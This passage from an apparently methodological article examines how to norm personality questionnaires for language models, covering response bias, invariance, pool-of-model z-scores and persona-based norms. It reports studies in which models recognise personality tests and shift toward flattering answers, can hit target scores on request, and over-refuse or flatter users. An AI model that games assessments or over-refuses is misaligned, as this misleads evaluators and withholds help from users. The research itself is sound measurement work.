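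raw score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

When p is one half, b cancels out of the score. With p at 0.2, the invented model scores 4.2 and gets a z-score of +0.7. On the IPIP-NEO-300, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6, at most a fifth of the bias reaches the score, so the 81% to 90% doesn't show that scores on that test are mostly bias. A balanced questionnaire is the better choice when the tester can choose. For an unbalanced one, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the answer options on half of the items. This is easy to do, but nobody has yet tested whether it works.

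Balancing removes only a bias that is equally strong on both kinds of item. The equation also assumes that every item is equally easy to agree with, but real items differ. If people have an average b of 0.2 on a scale because of the items' wording, a model with a b of 0.2 is not unusual. A tester should therefore compute the human mean and standard deviation separately for the two halves of the scale and give the model a z-score on each. If the z-scores roughly agree after flipping, response bias is not a serious problem for that scale. If they are as far apart as +1.3 and −1.6, a single percentile is misleading, and the report should show both z-scores.

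This check is still needed when Cronbach's alpha is high. Alpha measures how consistently items rise and fall together, and many papers cite it as evidence that a test works on models. But a respondent who agrees with everything is also very consistent on a scale with only forward-keyed items. Across 29 scales and tasks, 24 of them about risk, the average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −.95 for models, −.41 for people). Models' alphas were .85 to .96 on scales with almost no reverse-keyed items, but the correlation between items was near zero on balanced scales.

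### Whether the items form the same traits

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the 50-item IPIP test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of the million OpenPsychometrics respondents. They subtracted the average flipped answer on reverse-keyed items from the average answer on forward-keyed items and called the difference "agree bias". This is twice the b of Meyer and colleagues. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. All three models leaned towards agreement, but the larger panel of 56 did not show this pattern.

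Sühr and colleagues then asked whether the models' answers group into five traits. People who agree with one extraversion item tend to agree with the others, but their answers to these items reveal little about how tidy they are. Factor analysis looks for such groups of items in the correlations between answers. It needs respondents who differ, but the models gave nearly identical answers each time, so the researchers had each model answer the BFI-2, a 60-item test, as 100 different people described to it.

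None of the models produced the five clean groups that people do. The comparative fit index measures how well a proposed set of traits explains the correlations, and by convention 0.95 or more is acceptable. For the five-trait model, GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best and GPT-3.5 fell as low as 0.24. The alphas were still between 0.70 and 0.94, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign that the test was working. The fit was so poor that Sühr and colleagues could not run the standard test of metric and scalar invariance, which first requires an acceptable fit in each group.

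Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, showed that average scores can mislead when a model's answers lack the structure found in people's answers. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in Britain and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. One was the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits including honesty-humility, and the other measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-3.5 had a higher average cruelty score than people. But its runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on cruelty (r = .40). Among people, the correlation was negative (r = −.33), as one would expect of near opposites, so the cruelty scale probably didn't measure cruelty in GPT-3.5.

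Peereboom and colleagues looked for groups of items in HEXACO answers from people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The people's answers formed groups that mostly matched the intended traits. In both models, the main group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from unrelated traits. A response bias that varies from run to run would produce this pattern.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 400 "respondents" were one model answering repeatedly at different temperature settings. If one person took a test on 400 days, the small changes in their answers would not necessarily follow the five or six traits that distinguish 400 people. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population. Simulated persons, as in Sühr and colleagues' study, provide more variation, but they test a model's ability to play characters. Meyer and colleagues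 avoid both problems by counting each model as one respondent, but this leaves a sample of only 56.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human samples often fail tests of fit and invariance too, so it calls these tests "trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of how well a model simulates personality. The human data in both earlier papers support the premise, since people reached a fit of only 0.71 in the comparison that Sühr and colleagues used and 0.75 on the HEXACO-60. A tester shouldn't reject a model's answers merely for missing a cutoff that people miss too. The objection is much weaker for the forward-reverse correlation check, which people pass easily and models fail. And when two human populations fail an invariance test, researchers usually conclude that their averages aren't safe to compare, so human failures give little reason to compare models with people.

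Newer models can do better on structure. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer a Big Five test as particular people and compared the answers with those people's own. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the human grouping of items even when given only demographic information. Qwen 3.5 Plus did not when given only the person's answers from experiments on heuristics and biases. Reproducing the grouping establishes only configural invariance, however, and giving a model a human percentile requires scalar invariance.

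### Tests that a model recognises

People who know that someone is assessing their personality tend to describe themselves favourably, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024; later published in *PNAS Nexus*), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues found a similar effect in models by changing how many items of a 100-item Big Five test they put in one prompt. When they went from one item per prompt to twenty, GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Scores on all five traits shifted in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Against the invented norm used above, this change in prompt layout would move GPT-4's agreeableness from a z-score of −0.1 to +1.0.

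The shift probably happens because models recognize the test. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, one item per prompt produced about the same shift as five items without the announcement. The effect varied widely between models. Going from one to ten items per prompt shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by 0.18. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect's size in current ones.

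The forward-reverse check can't detect this bias. A model that gives flattering answers agrees with "I sympathise with others" and disagrees with "I insult people", as an agreeable respondent would, so the formula counts the flattery as part of the trait. Meyer and colleagues point this out. If every model shifts by the same amount, ρ doesn't change. Balanced keying doesn't help much either. In GPT-4, rewriting all the items as reverse-keyed roughly halved the shift, but at 0.54 standard deviations it was still large.

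A tester can give the model one item per conversation or the whole questionnaire in one prompt, and it is unclear which makes for the fairer comparison with human norms. Many researchers prefer one item per conversation because it gives the model fewer clues that it is taking a test. However, the people in the norm group knew they were taking a personality test, and their averages already include some self-flattery. Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt is closer to what they experienced. A careful tester would run both versions and treat the gap between the two z-scores as part of the uncertainty.

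Models may also be able to reproduce the scoring key, which few people in a norm group could do. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models on four well-known questionnaires, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.95 out of 1. GPT-5 could state the points for each answer option with an average error of 0.02. When asked to answer an item to get a given score, it missed by 0.11 points on average.

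Han and colleagues call this contamination, meaning that the questionnaires were in the training data. Some of their evidence can be explained without contamination, because anyone who knows what extraversion is can tell that an item about being talkative measures it. A better test of memory is to hide the key word of an item and ask the model to supply it. Models succeeded 41% of the time on average, though GPT-5 reached 79%. Salecha and colleagues found about the same desirability bias with paraphrased items, so a model doesn't seem to need the exact wording to recognise a personality test. Rewriting the items is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

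Han and colleagues showed that models can hit a target score on request, but not whether they do so unprompted or how much contamination changes ordinary test results. Until someone measures that effect, contamination is a reason to prefer obscure or newly written items, but not to correct scores.

### Descriptive scores and recognisable profiles

Many researchers, including Shao and colleagues, answer these criticisms by claiming less. Fedorinina and colleagues write that they use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for patterns of questionnaire answers, and that the profiles are not evidence of traits in the human sense. (The title of their paper, which asks whether your LLM is an aggressive narcissist with depression, is harder to reconcile with this.)

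This position is reasonable, but it still requires invariance, because the difficulty lies in comparing the model with people. The invented model above agreed more with kind statements than 90% of people do, and more with unkind statements than 94% of people do. Both comparisons describe its answers without assuming any inner life. Calling the model "more agreeable than 90% of people" also predicts how it would compare with people on other items measuring the same trait, and the reverse-keyed items already contradict that prediction. A purely descriptive score has to name the items it describes, but readers usually see only the name of the trait.

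Another defence is that models' scores are too distinctive and stable to be meaningless. Shao and colleagues could identify which of their nine models had produced a set of answers, and repeated runs gave very similar results. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that most models' Big Five profiles barely changed when the models took on personas.

But a stable bias can identify a model just as well as a stable trait can. The invented model could produce a forward mean of 4.6 and a reverse mean of 3.4 on every run, and its tendency to agree would make it easy to recognise. Shao and colleagues also used the pattern of unanswered items to identify models, and this may reflect how readily a model refuses rather than any trait. Stable scores aren't necessarily useful. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the stable Big Five profiles failed to predict what the models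 did in behavioural tasks.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated the two explanations. They had ten open-source models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is, and collected about 75 million ratings. They then divided the variation in the ratings into four parts: what all the models agree on about a word, a model's general tendency to rate high or low (response bias), a model's particular view of a particular word, and noise. The particular views made up 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it suggests a gender. A model's particular views on one quality were also easier to predict from its own views on the other qualities than from other models' views.

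So models differ in ways that response bias can't explain. This makes it more plausible that a better test could find stable dispositions in them, but it doesn't validate the existing scores, because an unusual view of a word such as "thunder" is not a personality trait. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether these differences predict behaviour. A similar test for personality questionnaires would be simple to run on data that Shao and colleagues have already released. Researchers could estimate each model's bias, remove it from the answers, fill in or drop the unanswered items in the same way for all models, and see whether the nine models are still easy to tell apart.

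## Scoring a model against other models

Some tests have no human norms. An AI-native instrument is a test whose items describe the behaviour of AI systems, so people often can't answer them. One item is about whether the respondent would rather refuse too many requests than too few, and another is about whether it reminds users that it is a language model. The usual baseline for these tests is a pool of models.

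A pool of models can also be the better baseline for tests that people can answer, such as the Big Five test in *MindShift*. If a company is choosing between three chatbots and all three score above the 90th percentile of people, comparing them with people does little to help it choose.

*Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, a questionnaire about the inner states that models attribute to themselves, uses neither kind of norm group. It compares a model's ordinary answers with those it gives when simulating a human, so the result depends on how the model simulates human answers.

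### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours that other researchers had found to vary between models, such as over-refusal, flattery and unrequested detail. The items cover twelve topics, each with 20 statements to agree or disagree with and five multiple-choice scenarios. About half of the statements are reverse-keyed. In March 2026, he had 25 models from 17 developers answer every item 30 times.

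He then ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, settled on five factors, and kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one. Scores on each factor run from 1 to 5, and he converted them to z-scores within the pool.

| Factor | Items | High scorers describe themselves as | Direction that raises the score | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | adaptable and engaged | disagreement | .972 | .18 |
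| Deference | 26 | keeping to the request and withholding judgement | disagreement | .974 | −.10 |
| Guardedness | 16 | cautious and quick to refuse | agreement | .936 | −.14 |
| Boldness | 10 | original and opinionated | agreement | .930 | .10 |
| Verbosity | 19 | adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | agreement | .940 | .40 |

Scores from the first 15 runs correlate at .965 or higher with scores from the last 15, so 30 runs are enough to establish how a model answers.

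The five factors themselves are less secure, because 25 respondents are very few for 240 items. Contreras had planned to use a standard statistical rule to set the number of factors. The rule gave 19, most of them small and hard to interpret, so he compared several solutions and chose five. The five-factor model fits poorly, with a comparative fit index of .646. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality, used only simple composite scores, on the grounds that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis.

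Contreras relies on replication instead. The factors reappeared in the second half of the runs with a congruence of at least .957. Congruence measures how similar the items' loadings are in two analyses, and .95 conventionally counts as equivalent. However, both halves come from the same 25 models, so this is mostly further evidence that each model answers consistently. In a harder test, he dropped one developer's models at a time and repeated the analysis. At least 90 of the 100 items stayed on their original factor each time, but the congruence of Verbosity fell to .611 without OpenAI's four models. A different pool of models could therefore change the scales as well as the norms.

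The scoring key in the paper's appendix shows that all five scales are one-sided, although Contreras warns only about Boldness and Verbosity. He wrote a balanced set of statements, but the ones that survived on each scale all count in the same direction. Agreement lowers the score on every Responsiveness and Deference item and raises it on every item of the other three scales. Under Meyer and colleagues' equation, a model's entire response bias then goes into its score.

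Gemma 3 27B, for example, has the lowest Responsiveness score in the pool, 1.49, and the highest Verbosity score, 4.35. Its Responsiveness score means that its average answer to the 29 statements was 4.51, between "agree" and "strongly agree". Yet those statements include both that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly. A tendency to agree with everything would explain both extreme scores.

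The correlations between the scales partly fit this explanation. A general tendency to agree should make Responsiveness and Deference rise together, and make each of them fall as the other three rise. The three largest correlations have the predicted sign: .43 between Responsiveness and Deference, −.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, and −.64 between Deference and Guardedness. The other seven are weak, so response bias can't be the full explanation. Contreras released the answers to all 240 statements, so anyone can apply the forward-reverse check to his original, balanced topics.

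### Which models belong in the pool

The pool should fit the purpose of the comparison. A company comparing products on sale should use those products, while a researcher asking what is normal for current models needs a wider range. Contreras sought a wide range of models, including large and small, open and closed models from five countries. He collected the self-reports between 19 and 26 March 2026, so a newer model would be compared with older ones.

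One unusual model can change every model's scores. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, scored 1.81 on Verbosity, more than a point below the next-lowest model, GLM-5, which gives it a z-score of −3.72. Its score inflates the standard deviation, which makes the other models look more alike than they are. GLM-5 has a z-score of −1.50 with Nano in the pool and −2.56 without it. Nano wasn't in the original plan, but Contreras added it and two other models after access problems forced him to drop three.

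This is a reason to look at the individual scores before trusting the mean and standard deviation. If one model is far from the rest, a tester can report z-scores with and without it, or use percentiles. Percentiles depend only on rank, so GLM-5 is second from the bottom however far below it Nano is. Nano's score isn't a reason to exclude small models in general. Contreras tested whether a model's size, country of origin or architecture predicted its self-reported profile, and found no association that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though with 25 models only large differences would have.

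### One vote per model or per developer

In Contreras's pool, OpenAI has four models, Anthropic and Google have three each, DeepSeek has two and thirteen other developers have one each. If every model is weighted equally, OpenAI has four times as much influence on the mean as Meta. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may add less information than the same number of independent models would. In the extreme case where each developer's models were identical, the pool's mean would be only about as precise as one from 12 independent models (25² / (4² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 13) = 12.3).

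How similar a developer's models are depends on the trait. The three Claude models have Responsiveness z-scores of 1.48, 1.56 and 1.69, so they are nearly identical on that trait. On Verbosity, three of OpenAI's models score between 0.31 and 0.36, but the fourth, Nano, falls outside that range.

Dropping a developer altogether shows how much its models matter. On Guardedness, the three Claude models score −1.98, −2.54 and −0.86, which pulls the pool's mean down and widens its spread. Without them, the remaining 22 models have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.74, measured on the old z-score scale. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model, had a z-score of −0.32, which becomes

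(−0.32 − 0.24) / 0.74 = −0.76

Under IPIP's half-a-standard-deviation convention, removing the Claude models moves Llama from "average" to "low", even though its answers are the same. If the Claude models stay in but each developer's models are averaged first, so that every developer counts equally, Llama's z-score is −0.37. The weighting matters much less here than whether the pool includes Anthropic's models.

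Giving each developer equal weight is the better default for describing what is typical of the industry, while giving each model equal weight suits a buyer choosing from a list of products. Weighting models by how many people use them would describe the typical conversation, but this requires usage figures that developers may not publish.

### Matching the settings

Contreras queried the models through their programming interfaces, with a short system prompt, a temperature of 1.0, and the least restrictive safety filters where a developer offered a choice. Most users encounter models under different settings. For example, a company's system prompt might tell its chatbot to decline questions about anything except the company's products. That instruction alone could make the chatbot look highly guarded when it is scored against this pool.

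A tester who wants to know about the underlying model should run it under the pool's settings. If the tester wants to know about the finished chatbot, it's better to give every model in the pool the company's system prompt and retest them all. Otherwise the z-score mixes differences between the models with differences between the prompts.

### Leaving out the scored model

Contreras's z-scores compare each model with a pool that includes it. A model with an extreme score pulls the mean towards itself and widens the standard deviation, so it looks less extreme than it is. The new values below are calculated from his published z-scores.

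| Model and scale | z-score in the full pool | Left out of the pool | New z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Guardedness | −1.98 | itself | −2.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Guardedness | −1.98 | all three Claude models | −3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Verbosity | −3.72 | itself | −6.00 |

Leaving the model out of the pool makes little difference to ordinary scores but more to extreme ones. In a pool of 25, a z-score of 1 becomes 1.04, whereas a z-score of 3 becomes 3.9. A tester who wants to know how a model differs from rival products should also leave out its siblings, because they aren't rivals. But each developer's models are then scored against a slightly different pool, so these z-scores shouldn't be used to rank models, which requires the same pool for every model.

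### What 25 models can establish

Sampling error is negligible with 603,322 people but matters a great deal with 25 models. The table below gives the basic quantities for n models, assuming they are a random sample from a larger population and their scores follow a bell curve. The second column uses the size of Contreras's pool as n, and the third uses the size of the set that Shao and colleagues tested.

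| Quantity | 25 models | 9 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean, 1/√n | 0.20 SD | 0.33 SD |
| Relative error of the standard deviation, 1/√(2(n − 1)) | 14% | 25% |
| Largest possible z-score, (n − 1)/√n | 4.80 | 2.67 |
| Step between percentiles, 100/n | 4 points | 11 points |

The limit on z-scores applies when the pool includes the scored model. If 24 models have the same score and the 25th is higher by a distance D, the mean rises by D/25, so the outlier is 24D/25 above it. The sample standard deviation is D/5. The outlier's z-score is therefore 4.8, whether D is a tenth of a point or four points. In a pool of nine, the same calculation gives a limit of about 2.7, so a rule that flags z-scores above 3 could never flag anything.

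The errors in the mean and the standard deviation combine. For a model outside the pool, the standard error of its z-score is roughly

√(1/n + z² / (2(n − 1)))

The standard error of a z-score of 2 is 0.35 with 25 models and 0.60 with nine. The 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.7 with 25 models and from about 0.8 to 3.2 with nine. With nine models, the tester can say that the score is probably above average but not whether it is unusual.

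Percentiles are coarse and uncertain. A model that outscores 20 of 25 others is at the 80th percentile, with a standard error of 8 points. Reporting "20 of 25" is more honest than a percentile because it shows readers the size of the pool.

These errors matter only if the pool represents a larger population, such as current models in general or those due next year. If a company is choosing among nine products and has tested all nine, the pool is the whole population and its mean has no sampling error. When the pool does represent a larger population, the formulas understate the errors, because nobody draws models at random and related models aren't independent.

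### When all models answer alike

When all models answer almost alike, the pool's standard deviation is small, so a trivial difference can produce a large z-score. In an invented example, 25 models rate themselves on ten statements about honesty, and each model answers each statement 30 times. The pool averages 4.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the scored model averages 4.80. The scored model chose "agree" instead of "strongly agree" in about 30 more of its 300 answers than a typical model did, but its z-score is −2.5, which sounds like a warning about dishonesty.

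Psychologists call this narrowing of the spread "range restriction". It also magnifies random noise. If a model's answers vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 300 answers has a standard error of 0.02, which is half the pool's standard deviation in this example. If a tester ran the questionnaire only once, the standard error would be 0.13 and the z-score would be mostly noise.

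The scales in Contreras's test are a less extreme case, but the standard deviation between models still ranges from 0.32 points on the narrowest scale to 0.66 on the widest. A gap of 0.3 points is therefore a z-score of 0.9 on the narrowest scale and 0.5 on the widest, so the scale with a model's largest z-score isn't necessarily the one where its answers differ most from other models' answers. Reporting the raw gap next to the z-score solves most of this problem. It also helps to decide beforehand how large a raw gap must be to matter, for instance a quarter of a point, and to ignore smaller gaps whatever their z-scores.

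### What the pool hides

A comparison with other models can't detect a fault they all share. If every model on the market flatters its users, the one that flatters them least will get a low z-score for flattery and look blunt.

Llama's Guardedness score shows how this can mislead. Its z-score of −0.32 means it rated itself slightly less guarded than average. But the highest and lowest scores imply a pool average of about 3.97 out of 5, so Llama's raw score is about 3.8. Its average answer was therefore close to "agree" on a scale that includes statements like preferring to refuse a harmless request rather than fulfil a harmful one. Judging whether that is too cautious requires a fixed standard, such as the share of harmless requests that a model actually refuses.

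*AI Psychometrics* found something similar with a 120-item Big Five test written for people. The models converged on a shared profile, with smaller deviations characteristic of each developer's model family. Norms from a model pool subtract the shared profile and leave the deviations. This helps tell products apart, but someone worried about the whole industry would want to see the shared profile.

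AI-native tests can hide shared tendencies even before scoring starts. Contreras avoided words such as "always" and "never" because they produce uniform answers, and he avoided statements in which a model admits to doing something unnecessarily because models uniformly disagree with them. Four of the remaining statements still got nearly the same answer from all 25 models, and all four dropped out because of their low factor loadings. These decisions are sensible for a test meant to distinguish models, since an item that every model answers alike can't do that. But a tester who wants to know what models have in common should go back to the discarded items.

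### Self-descriptions and observed behaviour

A model's rank in the pool also depends on what the tester measures. Contreras gave the same 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. In one request, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. In another, the user is writing a thriller and wants a realistic scene about getting a fake driving licence. Contreras had 151 people rate 300 of the replies on five statements, one for each factor. For Guardedness, the statement was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three language models rated all 2,500 replies.

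The human ratings and the judges' ratings correlated at .51 on average, so both reflected real differences between models. Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only .09. Noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation, but after correcting for it, the correlations for four of the five factors were still between −.18 and .26. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at .40 before correction and .71 after, but its confidence interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

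The two methods can place the same model very differently:

| Model | Guardedness z-score, self-report | Guardedness z-score, human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.32 | +1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.98 | +0.27 |

Llama's self-report scores are typical of the pool, but human raters scored it as one of the most guarded models. Both columns use the same 25 models as the norm group, so changing the norm group can't resolve the disagreement.

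The human column is also imperfect, because raters saw 17 of Llama's replies but only eight of Claude Opus's, and not always to the same requests. A model could look guarded just because raters saw more of its replies to risky requests. The Guardedness ratings have a reliability of .62, so if new raters judged new replies, the best guess for Llama's score would fall from 1.92 to about 1.2 (0.62 × 1.92). That is still well above its self-report.

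A more serious objection is that most of the 20 requests, such as one about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, gave models little reason to be guarded. On the four requests that Contreras wrote to elicit guardedness, the self-reports correlated with the human ratings at .35, compared with −.14 across all 20. One would expect this if models accurately describe how they treat risky requests and the other 16 dilute the result. But each model had only about seven such ratings, and the confidence interval (−.05 to .62) includes zero. Contreras treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

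His items describe what models do and don't borrow human traits, so he concludes that the gap between self-report and behaviour is a property of self-report in language models. The one-sided scoring makes this less certain, because scores with a lot of response bias would predict behaviour poorly even if the models knew themselves well. The scenario items also cast doubt on the self-reports. They cover the same twelve topics as the statements, but the models' ranks on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −.07).

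A pool of rated behaviour is a better norm than a pool of self-reports for any claim about what users will experience. Most practical uses of a trait score involve such a claim, such as choosing a chatbot that won't refuse reasonable requests. A pool of self-reports is adequate for studying how a model describes itself, which may matter to a developer who wants its models to describe themselves accurately.

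Using language models as judges to rate every reply is cheaper, but their ratings can't simply replace human ones. The judges' Verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's, so the judges were largely measuring length. On Responsiveness, the self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at .53 and with people's at .18. A tester who had checked the questionnaire only against the judges would have thought it worked. The difference between the two correlations is just significant (p = .04) before correcting for the five factors examined, so it is a reason for caution more than an established bias.

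Human ratings needn't cost much. Contreras paid $2.50 for a session that yielded six usable ratings. At that price, three people could rate one reply from each of 25 models to each of the 20 requests for $625, not counting the recruitment platform's fees. Every model would have 60 ratings on the same requests, whereas in his study the median was 37 and the requests differed between models. The tester could also ask some of the company's support staff to answer the requests and mix their replies in with the models'. This would provide the human norm that the questionnaire lacks, because raters can judge whether a person held back as easily as whether a model did.

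## Scoring a model against simulated respondents

Getting people to answer a questionnaire takes money and time. A cheaper substitute is to have a language model answer it many times, each time as a different person. The tester writes or borrows short descriptions of people, called personas, and puts one in the prompt before each item. The model's answers under one persona make up a pseudo-respondent, which the tester scores like a person. Many pseudo-respondents can serve as a norm group.

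### Fifty personas, 1,250 pseudo-respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used this method on 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. One of their prompts describes somebody who loves mushroom ravioli, never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The model has to rate the statement "I value cooperation over competition" in a way that matches this description.

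Each pseudo-respondent combined one of 50 descriptions from PersonaChat, a data set of dialogues, with one of five phrases that introduce the test item and one of five wordings of the rating scale. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 pseudo-respondents per model. Each answered 419 items: the IPIP-NEO-300, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and eleven scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

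Serapio-García and colleagues used these scores to test whether the questionnaires work on language models at all, not as norms. They judged this mainly from correlations, which require respondents who differ from one another. The personas provided those differences, so the researchers could check whether personas that scored high on extraversion in one test also did so in the other. The average correlation between the two tests was .90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, an older Google model. It was close to zero for models not trained to follow instructions.

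This is good evidence that the larger models play a character consistently from one test to the next. It is much weaker evidence about the models' own character, because both sets of answers come from the same persona text. A model told to play a talkative character can score high on two extraversion tests by using the meaning of the word "talkative".

Anyone tempted to reuse the 1,250 profiles as a norm group should first count the people in it. There are at most 50, and two of the descriptions repeat others almost word for word with the sentences rearranged. The remaining variation comes from the wording of the prompt. If n profiles contain m versions of each persona, and a share s of the variance comes from the personas, the sample is worth about

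n / (1 + (m − 1) × s)

independent respondents. With 25 versions of each persona and a share of 0.8 (an invented figure), the 1,250 profiles are worth about 62. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this problem in another context: they considered conventional factor analysis inappropriate partly because the reused personas don't vary enough at random, and ran one only as an exploratory check.

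The norms would also depend on which model plays the personas. With the same 50 personas, the median agreeableness score on the Big Five Inventory was 3.33 for the smallest version of Flan-PaLM, 3.67 for the middle one and 3.89 for the largest. A chatbot scoring 3.7 would be above the median for the smallest version but below the median for the largest.

### MindShift's norms

*MindShift* does turn pseudo-respondents into norms. Its test is an adaptation of the MMPI-2, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. It uses fifteen scales for problems such as anxiety, depression and cynicism, and three more that check whether the answers are believable. The norms come from four steps:

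1. Take 100 personas from PersonaChat.
2. Write three short texts for each of the fifteen problems, describing its opposite, a mild form and a strong form. In the strong text for depression, the character reports suicidal thoughts and a sense of worthlessness.
3. Have each model take the test as every persona, once with no added text and once with each of the 45 texts.
4. Pool the results from 41 models and compute a mean and standard deviation for each scale.

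The paper gives the size of this pool as 135,000 "answers", which must mean completed tests, since a single model gives far more answers than that to individual statements. Even so, the number is hard to reconcile with the third step, which yields 4,600 tests per model, or 188,600 for 41 models. The pool may leave out some of the models, along with the tests without added texts, since 30 models with 4,500 tests each would give exactly 135,000, but this is a guess.

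*MindShift* rejects human norms because model averages differ from human averages. That isn't a sufficient reason, since norms are meant to show such differences. A lack of measurement invariance would be a better reason.

To see how much the choice of reference group matters, take an invented example in which a model agrees with 8 statements that indicate depression. The pseudo-respondents agree with 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and people agree with 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.

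- **Against pseudo-respondents:** T = 50 + 10 × (8 − 14) / 8 = 42.5
- **Against people:** T = 50 + 10 × (8 − 5) / 4 = 57.5

By *MindShift*'s bands, the first score is a decrease and the second is an increase. The model looks less depressed than average in one comparison because many characters in the norm group were told that they are in distress.

### Whether 30 and 70 still mean anything

*MindShift* calls T-scores above 70 high and scores below 30 low, and states that extreme scores usually indicate pathological traits and reduced adaptability. In human clinical use, a T-score of 70 is informative because few people in the norm group score that high and clinicians have studied the people who do.

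Neither reason applies here. Of the 46 conditions in step 3, 30 describe a problem in mild or strong form, so the group isn't a sample of healthy characters. Only two of the 46 directly target any given scale, but the texts overlap. For example, the text for strong anxiety also mentions low self-esteem and a possible inferiority complex. A T of 70 therefore means a score two standard deviations above the average for a group in which most characters were deliberately given problems. Nobody has followed up models with a T of 70 to find out what goes wrong with them.

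Models' average scores also hardly ever cross the cutoffs. *MindShift* reports average T-scores for 25 models on all 18 scales, using the personas without added texts. Of these 450 scores, one is below 30 (Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, with 28 for health concerns) and none is above 70. Each score is an average over 100 personas, and averages vary less than individual scores do, so cutoffs designed for one person's test are far too wide for them.

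The depression scores show how much this matters. Among the 25 models, they have a mean of 45.8 and a standard deviation of 6.4, instead of the 50 and 10 of the full norm group. Those two figures are enough to recompute each model's T-score with the 25 averages as the norm group:

| Model | Depression T, all pseudo-respondents | Depression T, 25 model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 63 | 77 |
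| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 44 | 47 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 37 | 36 |

Gemma-2 9B's depression score goes from moderately raised to "high" even though its answers are the same. Even the higher score would be a poor reason to call the model depressed. Falcon 7B Instruct scores 59 for depression, but *MindShift* treats its results as invalid because it answered "true" 96% of the time. Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5-72B have similarly shaped profiles, with above-average scores on at least 13 of the 15 problem scales and low scores for lying and defensiveness. A habit of answering "true" may explain all three profiles.

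Cutoffs for models would have to be based on how models behave. *MindShift* offers a possible starting point. On one set of reasoning questions, models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often when the prompt's tone changed from polite to rude (a rank correlation of .78), though on a second set the answers stayed consistent. If the correlation held up in a larger sample, a tester could look for the score above which answers become unacceptably unstable.

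None of this affects the benchmark's main results, which concern how well models take on a described problem. The accuracy measure depends only on which of two scores is higher, and that order is the same under any norms.

### How the spread of the personas sets the unit

The two columns of T-scores differ mainly because they use different units, since the unit is the norm group's standard deviation. In a mixed sample of models and personas, most of that standard deviation can come from the personas.

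Suppose that models differ in agreeableness with a standard deviation of 0.12 and that the personas a model plays differ with a standard deviation of 0.60. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the mixed sample is

√(0.12² + 0.60²) = 0.61

A model that scores 0.24 points above average then gets these results:

| Norm group | Standard deviation | z-score | T-score | Percentile on a bell curve |
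|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model averages | 0.12 | +2.0 | 70 | 98 |
| Models and personas mixed | 0.61 | +0.4 | 54 | 65 |

To reach a T of 70 in the mixed sample, a model would have to score 1.22 points above average, which is ten times the standard deviation between models. The sample therefore can't show that any model is abnormal, and a tester could mistake this for evidence that all of them are normal.

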